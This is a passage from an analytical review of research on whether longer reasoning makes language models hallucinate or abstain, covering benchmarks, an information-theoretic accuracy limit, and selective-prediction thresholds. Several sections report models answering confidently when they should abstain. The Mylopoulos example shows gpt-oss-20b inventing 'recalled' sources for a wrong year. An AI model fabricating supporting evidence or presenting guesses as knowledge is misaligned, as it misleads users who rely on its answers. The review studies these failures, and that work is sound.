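| Abstained | 500 | 290 |
| Answer rate | 50% | 71% |
| Error rate among answers | 40% | 55% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 39% |

Accuracy rises from 30% to 32%, while the hallucination rate nearly doubles. If the error rate among answers had stayed at 40%, answering 71% of the questions would have produced a hallucination rate of only 28%. The error rate rose because the model had abstained on questions it was less likely to get right. If it gives the same answers as before to the first 500 questions, then it gets 20 of the 210 newly answered questions right and 190 wrong, which raises the overall error rate.

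Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of change in real models by looking at questions where a model hallucinated at one reasoning level but not the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. The share was above 85% on the other two sets. Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction. Of the hallucinations it avoided at high effort, 93.1% became abstentions and the rest became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions.

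These shares are high partly because the models gave few correct answers at low effort. With few correct answers that could turn into errors, most new errors had to come from questions the models had declined to answer. Some answers would also change between two runs at the same effort, and the study didn't repeat runs to measure how many. But chance alone wouldn't raise gpt-oss-20b's hallucination rate by 25 points.

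For Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, by contrast, 71.5% of the hallucinations avoided by raising the reasoning budget from 256 to 512 tokens became correct answers. One question asked who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana turned ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model's reasoning stopped after working out the new birth year, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The model could already recall who was prime minister in each year but needed more reasoning to identify the right year.

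### How a guess gathers support

One SimpleQA question asks what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist in Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and abstained.

At high effort, the model started with 2008 and 2004 before settling on "maybe in 2005". It then "recalled" apparent evidence for that year, first a sentence announcing the award, then an entry on Mylopoulos's CV, then a list on the society's website. It had no access to any of these, and had noted earlier in the trace that it had no internet connection. It repeatedly wrote that it should answer only if it was sure, but each time it generated another supposed memory of 2005. It ended up "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

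An early mistake also made the correct answer harder to find. The trace gave 2001 as the year the society named its first fellows, which would rule out 1993, and the model never rechecked that date.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also found that gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers on SimpleQA first appeared, on average, 45.7% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They take this to mean that hallucinated answers appear earlier with longer reasoning, but that is true only relative to the length of the trace. If the high-effort traces were eight times as long, the wrong answers would first appear after about three times as many tokens. The more informative finding is that the wrong answers kept recurring after they first appeared, more often at higher effort.

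The examples don't establish that the invented evidence caused the model to answer. The model may already have favored 2005 and written the supporting details as a result. Deleting those details from the trace and letting the model continue would test this.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash may have abstained because its reasoning was cut off, rather than because of better judgment. The model was asked for the amount of a bail bond set in Florida in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, its reasoning stopped before it reached any figure, and it abstained. With 512, the summary of its reasoning described several news sources that all gave $2 million, and the model answered with that figure, although the bond was $3,000.

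### The information limit

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more reasoning may not raise accuracy. They treat a difficult factual question as an arbitrary fact, where the correct answer A is equally likely to be any of m candidates and the answers to other questions give no information about it. A stranger's birthday is approximately such a fact.

Let M be the trained model, T everything it writes while reasoning, and R its final response. For a given question, these form a chain:

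A → M → T → R

A fact can affect a model through its training data. The model then produces a reasoning trace, and its response depends on that trace. Without a search tool, the training data is the trace's only connection to the fact.

The mutual information I(A; M) is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about A. The information that M and T together provide about A can be split in two ways:

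I(A; M, T) = I(A; M) + I(A; T | M) = I(A; T) + I(A; M | T)

The term I(A; T | M) is zero, because someone who knows the model completely learns nothing more about the fact from its trace. The term I(A; M | T) can't be negative. So I(A; T) is at most I(A; M), and the same argument for the last step of the chain gives

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

A longer reasoning trace can use more of the information in the model, but the data-processing inequality implies that it can't contain more information about a fact than the model does.

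Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. Before anyone sees the response, the uncertainty about A is log₂ m bits. Afterward, log₂ m − I(A; R) bits remain. Someone who has seen R could identify A by first asking if R is correct, which takes at most 1 bit. If it isn't, which happens with probability P, identifying A takes at most another log₂ m bits. Therefore

log₂ m − I(A; R) ≤ 1 + P · log₂ m

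Accuracy is 1 − P, and I(A; R) is at most I(A; M), so

accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,024 candidates, log₂ m is 10. If the model has 2 bits of information about the answer, its accuracy can't exceed 30%, however long it reasons. The bound is loose when the model knows very little. If it has no information, the limit is 10%, although a blind guess would be right only about 0.1% of the time.

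Real questions are rarely arbitrary in this sense. A model can estimate when a scientist received an award from when the scientist was active, and the FRAMES questions require reasoning as well as recall. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the uncertainty before the response is lower than log₂ m when some answers are more likely than others, and a model can do well by guessing the likely ones. They also distinguish questions limited by information from those limited by computation, where the model has the facts but hasn't yet found or combined them. The prime minister question is limited by computation.

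I(A; M) was not estimated for any real question, so the limit can't show that o4-mini's accuracy stayed flat because the model had run out of information. That explanation is plausible, but accuracy would also stay flat if the model had more information and failed to retrieve it.

### Why the limit doesn't determine abstention

In this derivation, P includes abstentions as well as wrong answers. The limit therefore applies equally to a model that always guesses and one that always abstains. Since every answer is either right or wrong,

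hallucination rate ≥ answer rate − accuracy limit

If the accuracy limit is 30%, a model that answers 40% of the questions must get at least 10% of all questions wrong, and one that answers 90% must get at least 60% wrong. The mathematics doesn't determine how many questions the model answers. Zhao and colleagues observe that answer rates rise, but leave the cause for future work.

Reasoning could improve abstention even within this limit. Whether a model knows a date is a fact about the model, so evidence for it is available without a search tool. For example, a model that gives a different year each time it answers probably doesn't know the right one.

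In another experiment that supports this, the researchers sampled 15 traces for each question and took the most common answer. Accuracy barely changed for most models, but hallucination rates fell for all five models tested. They fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On SimpleQA, 56–97% of the avoided hallucinations became abstentions, depending on the model.

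GPT-5 mini and o3-mini hallucinated more when extra computation was used for one long trace, and less when it was used for many separate traces. This is probably because a guess in a single trace stays in the model's input and can influence everything after it, while separate traces can't influence each other. A system could also abstain when samples disagree or when confidence falls below a threshold.

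### Reasoning with a search tool

A search tool gives the model outside information, so the limit rises to what the model and the tool provide together. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, whose answers are hard to find because each question combines several obscure clues.

With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, increasing reasoning tokens nearly 20-fold did not change accuracy but raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

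With search, the hallucination rate fell because the model's answers were more accurate. The error rate among answers fell from 29% to 13%, while the answer rate rose only slightly, from 57.8% to 61.0%. However, a model that reasons longer with a search tool can also search more, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning itself.

### Effort settings in newer models

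Many of the models in the study date from 2025. For more recent ones, the best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. To penalize wrong guesses more than abstentions, its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero.

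Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This can rise because the model gets more questions right. Between low and high effort, GPT-5's rate by that definition rose from 76% to 82%, but the share of all questions it answered incorrectly rose only from 47.5% to 48.7%. The table converts results published in early 2026 to the share of all questions:

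| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | medium → high | 22.2% → 24.0% | 33.0% → 41.1% | −11 → −17 |
| gpt-oss-20B | low → high | 14.2% → 15.5% | 74.3% → 79.5% | −60 → −64 |
| gpt-oss-120B | low → high | 15.7% → 21.5% | 65.9% → 71.6% | −50 → −50 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium → xhigh | 37.7% → 43.8% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 0 → −1 |
| GPT-5 | low → high | 37.4% → 40.7% | 47.5% → 48.7% | −10 → −8 |
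| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | low → high | 47.1% → 55.9% | 44.9% → 40.1% | 2 → 16 |

All six models became more accurate with more reasoning effort, some by more than Zhao and colleagues' results would suggest. The five OpenAI models also gave more wrong answers, though GPT-5's increase is small and could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave fewer wrong answers.

The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered incorrectly again fell and then rose as reasoning effort increased, from 72.3% at minimal effort to 33.0% at medium and 41.1% at high. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern, with 43.0% wrong without reasoning, 37.7% at medium and 44.8% at "xhigh".

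For models from the second half of 2026, the available comparisons cover only the higher effort settings. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 an accuracy of 60% and a net score of 35 at "xhigh", and 61% and 37 at "max". The difference between accuracy and net score is the share of wrong answers, about 25% at "xhigh" and 24% at "max". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from that fall gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high and 43 at "xhigh". These two settings don't differ much in length. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 25.6 million output tokens at high and 32.3 million at "xhigh" across all of the company's benchmarks, an increase of 26%.

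In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous ones, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports these results for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Effort | Accuracy | Net score | Implied hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | about 13% |
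| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | about 13% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | about 12% |

This model gave slightly more correct answers at higher effort, with no visible increase in wrong ones. The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so a one-point change may not be real. They also don't show whether the model abstains more at low effort, where Zhao and colleagues' study found the largest differences.

Several OpenAI models up to early 2026 therefore guess more at higher effort, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the newest Claude models at their top settings do not.

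Differences between models can be larger than differences between effort levels. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate at "max" effort, as the company defines it, fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, while accuracy rose by 4 points. By the same definition, raising GPT-5.2's effort from medium to "xhigh" increased its hallucination rate by 19 points.

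A newer model, like a higher effort setting, can give both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Claude Fable 5. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was higher, at 67.2% compared with 65.4%, but it also guessed more often instead of abstaining. The share of all questions answered incorrectly rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%, so the net score didn't change.

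## Longer reasoning on questions that have no answer

In most tests on questions that lack a needed fact, longer reasoning made little difference to abstention or made models abstain less. One would expect it to improve abstention because, although reasoning can't recover a date that a model never learned, it could reveal that a question lacks a needed fact. For example, a model that tries to work out how many pens remain after a shop sells "some" of them will reach a subtraction with a number missing.

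### A benchmark of unanswerable questions

The broadest of these tests is *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta assembled from 20 datasets. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The researchers distinguish six kinds of question on which a model should abstain:

- Answer unknown: there is no documented, agreed answer, and adding details wouldn't help.
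- False premise: the question assumes something untrue, such as that some leopards have wings.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the information that comes with the question lacks a key detail, such as how many pens the shop sold.
- Underspecified intent: it is unclear what the user is asking, as in the question about *Casino Royale*.

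The Meta team made three of the datasets from well-known mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. For example, a word problem about a shop would become "How many pens remain?"

An automated judge, the language model Llama 3.1 8B, decides which responses are abstentions. It matched human labels on about 88% of a sample of responses. Errors at that rate shrink a difference between models but don't create one, provided they affect all models equally. For example, if the judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a true fall in abstention recall from 60% to 40% appears as a fall from 57.6% to 42.4%. Errors that depend on a model's style would be a bigger problem, and the sample can't rule them out for reasoning models because its responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models.

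The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were s1.1, a successor to s1-32B, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training emphasizes, even though s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the model it was built from.

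This comparison measures the effect of a whole training procedure, and longer traces are only one part of it. A model trained only on problems that have answers may learn to end every trace with an answer, regardless of length.

### Cutting the trace short

In a second experiment, the Meta team varied reasoning length within a single model, s1.1, by cutting off its reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it give a final answer. Accuracy on answerable questions improved as the limit rose. Abstention recall did not improve on the altered GSM8K problems, and it fell on UMWP, another set of unanswerable math word problems. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same trend. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

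The flat result on GSM8K is informative because the missing facts are easy to notice. Giving s1.1 up to eight times as many tokens did not make it abstain on more of those problems. The fall on UMWP is harder to interpret. A model that has to stop mid-calculation may express doubt only because it hasn't finished, and the judge would count that as an abstention. Such a model would also abstain more often on answerable questions, which abstention recall doesn't measure. Like other experiments that only shorten traces, this one doesn't test reasoning beyond the usual length.

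The models in *AbstentionBench*, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, using newer open models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop and abstain as soon as they noticed this.

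Taken together, the ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, a pattern driven by four of the six pairs. Every reasoning model did worse on the unanswerable questions. The damage from reasoning training therefore extends beyond the two models the Meta team compared. But the largest model in this newer test had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

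### Noticing without abstaining

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that a question has no answer, or because it detects this and answers anyway. The Meta team found signs of the second failure. Reasoning traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than final answers, but the models still gave definite answers.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured both kinds. They used a set of problems with missing premises and four parts of *AbstentionBench*, and had a language model read each trace to determine whether it recognized that information was missing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed the gap in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. Five people checked 200 abstentions and found that the model had identified the missing information in every one, so the results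 divide into three groups:

| Result on unanswerable questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed but did not abstain | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Did not notice | 54.7% | 47.1% |

Both models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the problem. But most of their failures, 67% for the DeepSeek model and 60% for the Qwen model, came from not detecting it. Even if they abstained every time they detected the problem, they would still fail to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions.

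Gu and colleagues also tried a different prompt, without further training. They told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, to say so if any was missing, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible.

| Model and prompt | Noticed | Abstained | Average tokens, unanswerable questions | Correct, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, standard | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
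| DeepSeek, check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 89.1% |
| Qwen, standard | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
| Qwen, check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 94.0% |

When their traces were about a third as long or shorter, the models abstained about three times as often, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. The shorter traces may not have caused the improvement in abstention, because the prompt also told the models what to look for. But a shortage of tokens can't explain why these models had abstained so rarely.

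Most of the DeepSeek model's gain came from abstaining more often when it detected that something was missing. With the new prompt, it abstained in 93% of those cases. Applying that rate to the 45.3% of cases it had detected before would give an abstention recall of 42%, so better detection explains only about 10 points of the gain. Training that rewards abstaining when information is missing can also narrow the gap.

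### Signs of solvability inside the model

A trace might not include everything the network has computed about a question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for evidence that models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions internally. They gave five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 1,000 mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an unrealistic condition. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution.

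The model failed in two ways. Sometimes it invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. Other times it kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. On one problem that used an undefined operation ⊗, the model repeatedly wrote "Wait", reread the description and proposed another meaning for the symbol.

Liu and colleagues interrupted these failed traces at many points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the traces that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at least once. A model with repeated chances can say "I don't know" by luck, so the researchers also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right reason. But the model can infer from that request that something is wrong with the question, whereas in the original task it had to discover this without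 a hint.

Another experiment avoided asking the model anything. For each token, the researchers took a vector x of values from inside the network and trained a simple classifier to compute

p = σ(θ · x)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They averaged p over all the tokens written so far, and counted the question as unanswerable if the average exceeded 0.5. They trained the classifier on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. Its accuracy rose steadily as a trace continued, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end.

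The network's internal values therefore contain information about whether a question has an answer. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that it detects problems its trace doesn't mention. When a trace mentions an undefined operation, the internal values will reflect those words, and the classifier may be detecting them. A classifier that worked before the trace mentioned a problem would be better evidence that the model detects problems without stating them.

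Liu and colleagues suggest that the models recognize the problem but are not confident enough to abstain. When they forced an answer, the models assigned a lower probability to "I don't know" in traces that ended in failure than in traces that ended in a correct abstention. This fits their explanation, but it would also be true if the models recognized the problem less clearly in the failed traces.

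### Missing facts often lengthen the trace

In 2025, Fan and colleagues reported in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* that models' reasoning traces are usually longer on unanswerable questions. If a model stopped when it found that a fact was missing, these traces would usually be shorter. Gu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that reasoning models overthink unsolvable problems instead of checking the premises.

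Liu and colleagues' measurements support this for most of the models they tested. SUM is their set of contest mathematics problems, and UMWP is a set of simpler word problems.

| Model | SUM tokens, answerable | SUM tokens, unanswerable | SUM abstention recall | UMWP tokens, answerable | UMWP tokens, unanswerable | UMWP abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,446 | 5,088 | 17% | 613 | 1,829 | 31% |
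| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,169 | 4,878 | 21% | 597 | 1,935 | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,671 | 3,820 | 37% | 384 | 539 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,245 | 4,411 | 47% | 1,317 | 1,906 | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,768 | 3,713 | 54% | 877 | 1,279 | 82% |

Traces were longer on unanswerable questions in nine of the ten comparisons, and about three times as long for the two smallest distilled models on UMWP. On SUM, the two Qwen3 models abstained most often and their traces hardly lengthened. With only five models, this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the extra tokens came mostly from failed attempts to find an answer.

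A fixed length limit can't distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 1,829 tokens on unanswerable word problems and 3,446 on answerable contest problems, so a limit low enough to stop it on the unanswerable problems would also cut it off on many solvable ones.

### How long people take

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people also spend longer on questions that have no answer. They recruited 126 participants online and analyzed the results of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant answered six questions from a pool of 24, half mathematics and half common sense. Half of the questions in each group were unanswerable. Participants first chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed either an answer or an explanation of what was missing.

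The researchers found no credible difference in response time between answerable and unanswerable questions. In their analysis of the logarithm of response time, the estimated difference was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.19. If this is a difference in log time, answerable questions took an estimated 3% longer, with a plausible range from 13% less time to 21% more. A modest difference in either direction would fit the data, so the study doesn't show that people spend equal time on both kinds of question.

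Traces from four small reasoning models were 20% longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, averaging 1,261 tokens compared with 1,055. The evidence was weaker across the larger group of reasoning models in the study, with an 85% probability that traces were longer on unanswerable questions.

The results for mathematics suggest that people may stop when they notice that information is missing. Hard answerable problems took them about 39% longer than unanswerable ones, on the same scale. The difficulty of the original problem had no clear effect on how long they spent on unanswerable versions. A person who sees that a number is missing doesn't need to do the rest of the calculation.

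Response time measures thinking time only indirectly. It includes reading and typing, and explaining what is missing may take more or less time than writing out a solution, so a difference in thinking time could fail to show up in the total. The common-sense questions also weren't matched pairs, so some may have been harder than others for reasons unrelated to whether they had an answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend asking people to think aloud in future studies, and treat their own results as a reference point rather than a general account of human reasoning.

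Participants were better than the models at identifying unanswerable questions, but they had an easier task. They saw an example of each kind of question beforehand and then chose between two buttons. The models' prompt also mentioned missing information, but the models had to express any doubt in their own words.

### The first quarter of the trace

Tsvilodub and colleagues also had a language model label each sentence of the reasoning traces by whether it mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, the first such sentence appeared within about the first 25% of the trace, so most of the text came after it.

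That position may be too early, because a single sentence wrongly labeled as mentioning missing information can shift it. The labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, the average of the accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't. If the labeling model wrongly marked 5% of ordinary sentences, for instance, it would mark at least one of the first 20 in 64% of traces.

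A model may also write that information is missing before it has reached a conclusion. For example, it may write that a price is not given and then find it in the next line, so the text that follows can be a useful check. In the failures Liu and colleagues describe, however, the models continued long after they had correctly identified what was missing.

### Five assigned lengths

In the experiments so far, researchers either cut traces short or compared models with different training. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, instead used five prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. The main test had 31 questions that Bogdan considered impossible to settle: 20 forecasts, nine questions about invented things and two strategic dilemmas. Every question offered "cannot be determined" as an option, and only that option counted as correct. Seven models answered every question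 five times with each prompt.

| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason step by step, with no set length | 62.1% |

Reasoning had little effect on accuracy on 14 arithmetic and probability questions that had definite answers. Accuracy was 83.7% without reasoning and, on average, less than two points lower with it.

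More than two-thirds of the fall in the rate on the undetermined questions came between answering directly and reasoning in up to three steps. From three steps to about 15, the rate fell by only 2.1 points. The last prompt doesn't extend this range, because it lets the model choose its own length, which may be fewer than 15 steps. Mistral 7B wrote about seven in a pilot. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of adding reasoning than about the effect of lengthening it.

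The effect also varied between models. It was clear for three Qwen2.5 models, in the same direction but less conclusive for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and unclear for Mistral 7B. Phi-3.5 showed the opposite effect when Bogdan compared undetermined questions with controls, but its accuracy on the controls had fallen by more than 20 points. None of the seven models had been trained specifically to use long reasoning, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

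The main analysis, which Bogdan registered before collecting the data, gave a probability of almost 100% that reasoning hurt more on undetermined questions than on the controls. When an additional check allowed the effect to vary by question, the probability fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% threshold set for the main test. The study used only 45 questions, so it matters which ones the researcher chose.

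The number of steps the models actually wrote gave the opposite result. More steps went with better recognition of undetermined questions, relative to the controls. But this natural variation in length was misleading, because more steps again went with worse recognition when Bogdan used only the differences in length that came from the assigned prompts.

A more basic objection to the scoring is that a model hasn't necessarily made a mistake when it reasons its way to a reasonable forecast. One question in Bogdan's collection is whether physicists will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. Nobody can be certain, but "no" is a reasonable answer. Twenty of the 31 questions are forecasts, so part of the fall may be a change from caution to reasonable guessing.

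Some invented terms may also leave a question answerable. A question in the pilot defines a "fnobel" as a sequence whose terms satisfy

aₖ₊₁ ≤ aₖ · (1 + 1/k)

and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … is one. These terms follow the formula 2 − 1/k. Each is larger than the one before by 1/(k(k + 1)), and the rule allows an increase of aₖ/k, which is at least 1/k. The sequence therefore satisfies the condition, though the question also mentions an "order" that the definition never uses. With longer reasoning, Mistral 7B chose "cannot be determined" more often, which Bogdan counts as an improvement. It may have been moving away from the right answer.

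### Medical questions with details removed

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify and remove details needed to answer the questions, and added an option to abstain.

Turning on the thinking mode of Qwen models made them slightly more accurate but slightly less likely to abstain, on both question sets in the study. Prompting models to reason step by step made almost no difference to abstention. These effects are much smaller than the 24% drop reported in *AbstentionBench*, perhaps because an abstention option in the list signals that the model doesn't have to choose a diagnosis or treatment.

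The researchers also measured confidence with conformal prediction. For each question, this method produces a set of options that should include the correct one about 90% of the time, so a larger set means the model is less certain. Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing important details did, so the models' uncertainty depended more on the question's format than on whether it included the facts needed to answer it.

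Human reviewers considered abstention appropriate for 78% of the altered questions they labeled. The rest could still have a best answer, so a benchmark that treats every altered question as unanswerable would count some good answers as failures. The reviewers' labels supported 71% of the models' abstentions, but the models abstained on only 13% of the questions where the reviewers would have. That low baseline matters more here than a small loss from reasoning.

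### Questions about what a robot has seen

Some questions can't be answered from what the model has observed. A household robot that hasn't entered the bathroom, for example, can't tell whether the floor there is wet. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from recorded views of indoor spaces, with 1,636 answerable questions and as many unanswerable ones. People recognized 91% of the unanswerable questions, while the best model in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 43%.

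The researchers compared ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images. The published figures also make it possible to calculate how often each version abstained on an answerable question:

| Model size (parameters) | Abstention recall, ordinary → reasoning | Abstained on answerable questions, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.6% → 25.6% | 11.9% → 8.6% |
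| 4 billion | 27.9% → 27.1% | 6.7% → 6.1% |
| 8 billion | 33.9% → 27.0% | 7.5% → 5.3% |
| 32 billion | 31.3% → 21.7% | 4.5% → 2.0% |

The smallest reasoning model abstained more often when it should have and less often when it shouldn't have. The larger reasoning models abstained less on both kinds of question, which looks more like a general shift toward answering than a loss of the ability to tell the two kinds apart. Reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's abstention recall only slightly, from 44.1% to 43.1%. As in the Meta team's comparison, the two Qwen versions differ in training as well as in trace length.

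Unanswerable questions also affected how an agent explored a simulated home. It processed 51 frames on average when the question was ambiguous, compared with 36 when it was clear. But the ambiguous question did not consistently lengthen the agent's path. Among 100 successful runs, the path was longer in 44 and shorter in 40.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than reasoning. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a general instruction about when to abstain, its abstention recall rose from 29% to 76%. But its abstention rate on answerable questions also rose, from about 9% to 58%, so the instruction mostly made the model abstain more often whether or not a question was answerable.

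## Using the trace to decide when to stop and abstain

A model may be likely to get an answerable question wrong. A system can then withhold the model's answer if it has a signal that distinguishes likely errors from likely successes. Researchers have tried using the probability the model assigns to its answer, its stated confidence and the length of its trace as signals. More reasoning can make such a signal more useful, but the main evidence for this comes from 30 math problems.

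### Answering above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answers that score below a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to weigh errors against rejections. Researchers usually call the share of questions a system answers "coverage" and the share of those answers that are wrong "selective risk".

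Suppose a model answers ten questions with these levels of confidence:

| Confidence | 99% | 96% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

With the same scoring as before, one point for a correct answer and a loss of c points for a wrong one, three thresholds give these results:

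| Threshold | Answer rate | Selective accuracy | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 6 | 2 | −74 |
| 50% | 70% | 71% | 5 | 3 | −35 |
| 95% | 20% | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Plotting selective accuracy against answer rate for every possible threshold gives a curve that shows how many answers the system must give up to reach a certain accuracy. The best point on the curve depends on the penalty. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero when

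p > c / (1 + c)

Answering therefore always raises the expected score if there is no penalty for errors. If an error loses one point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. If an error loses 20 points, confidence must be above about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibration alone isn't enough. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is calibrated, but any confidence threshold makes it answer either every question or none.

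The confidence must also rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 83%. A score unrelated to correctness would have an AUROC of 50%.

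### More reasoning before a thresholded answer

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes confidence thresholds work better. They gave the 30 problems of AIME 2024 to s1-32B and to R1-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used budget forcing to set the trace length to every multiple of 100 tokens from 500 to 8,000, and had each model answer at each length. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the digits of its answer. They then applied thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95, withholding answers whose confidence fell below the threshold.

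With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every problem and became more accurate as their reasoning budget grew. With high thresholds, they answered few problems at small budgets and more at larger ones. Selective accuracy sometimes fell as the budget grew, because the models were answering more problems. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose, even though it was finding new correct answers.

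With a penalty of one point per error, which Jurayj and colleagues call "Jeopardy odds", a threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores. Under this penalty, R1-32B also scored much higher than s1-32B at large budgets, although the two scored similarly when errors were not penalized.

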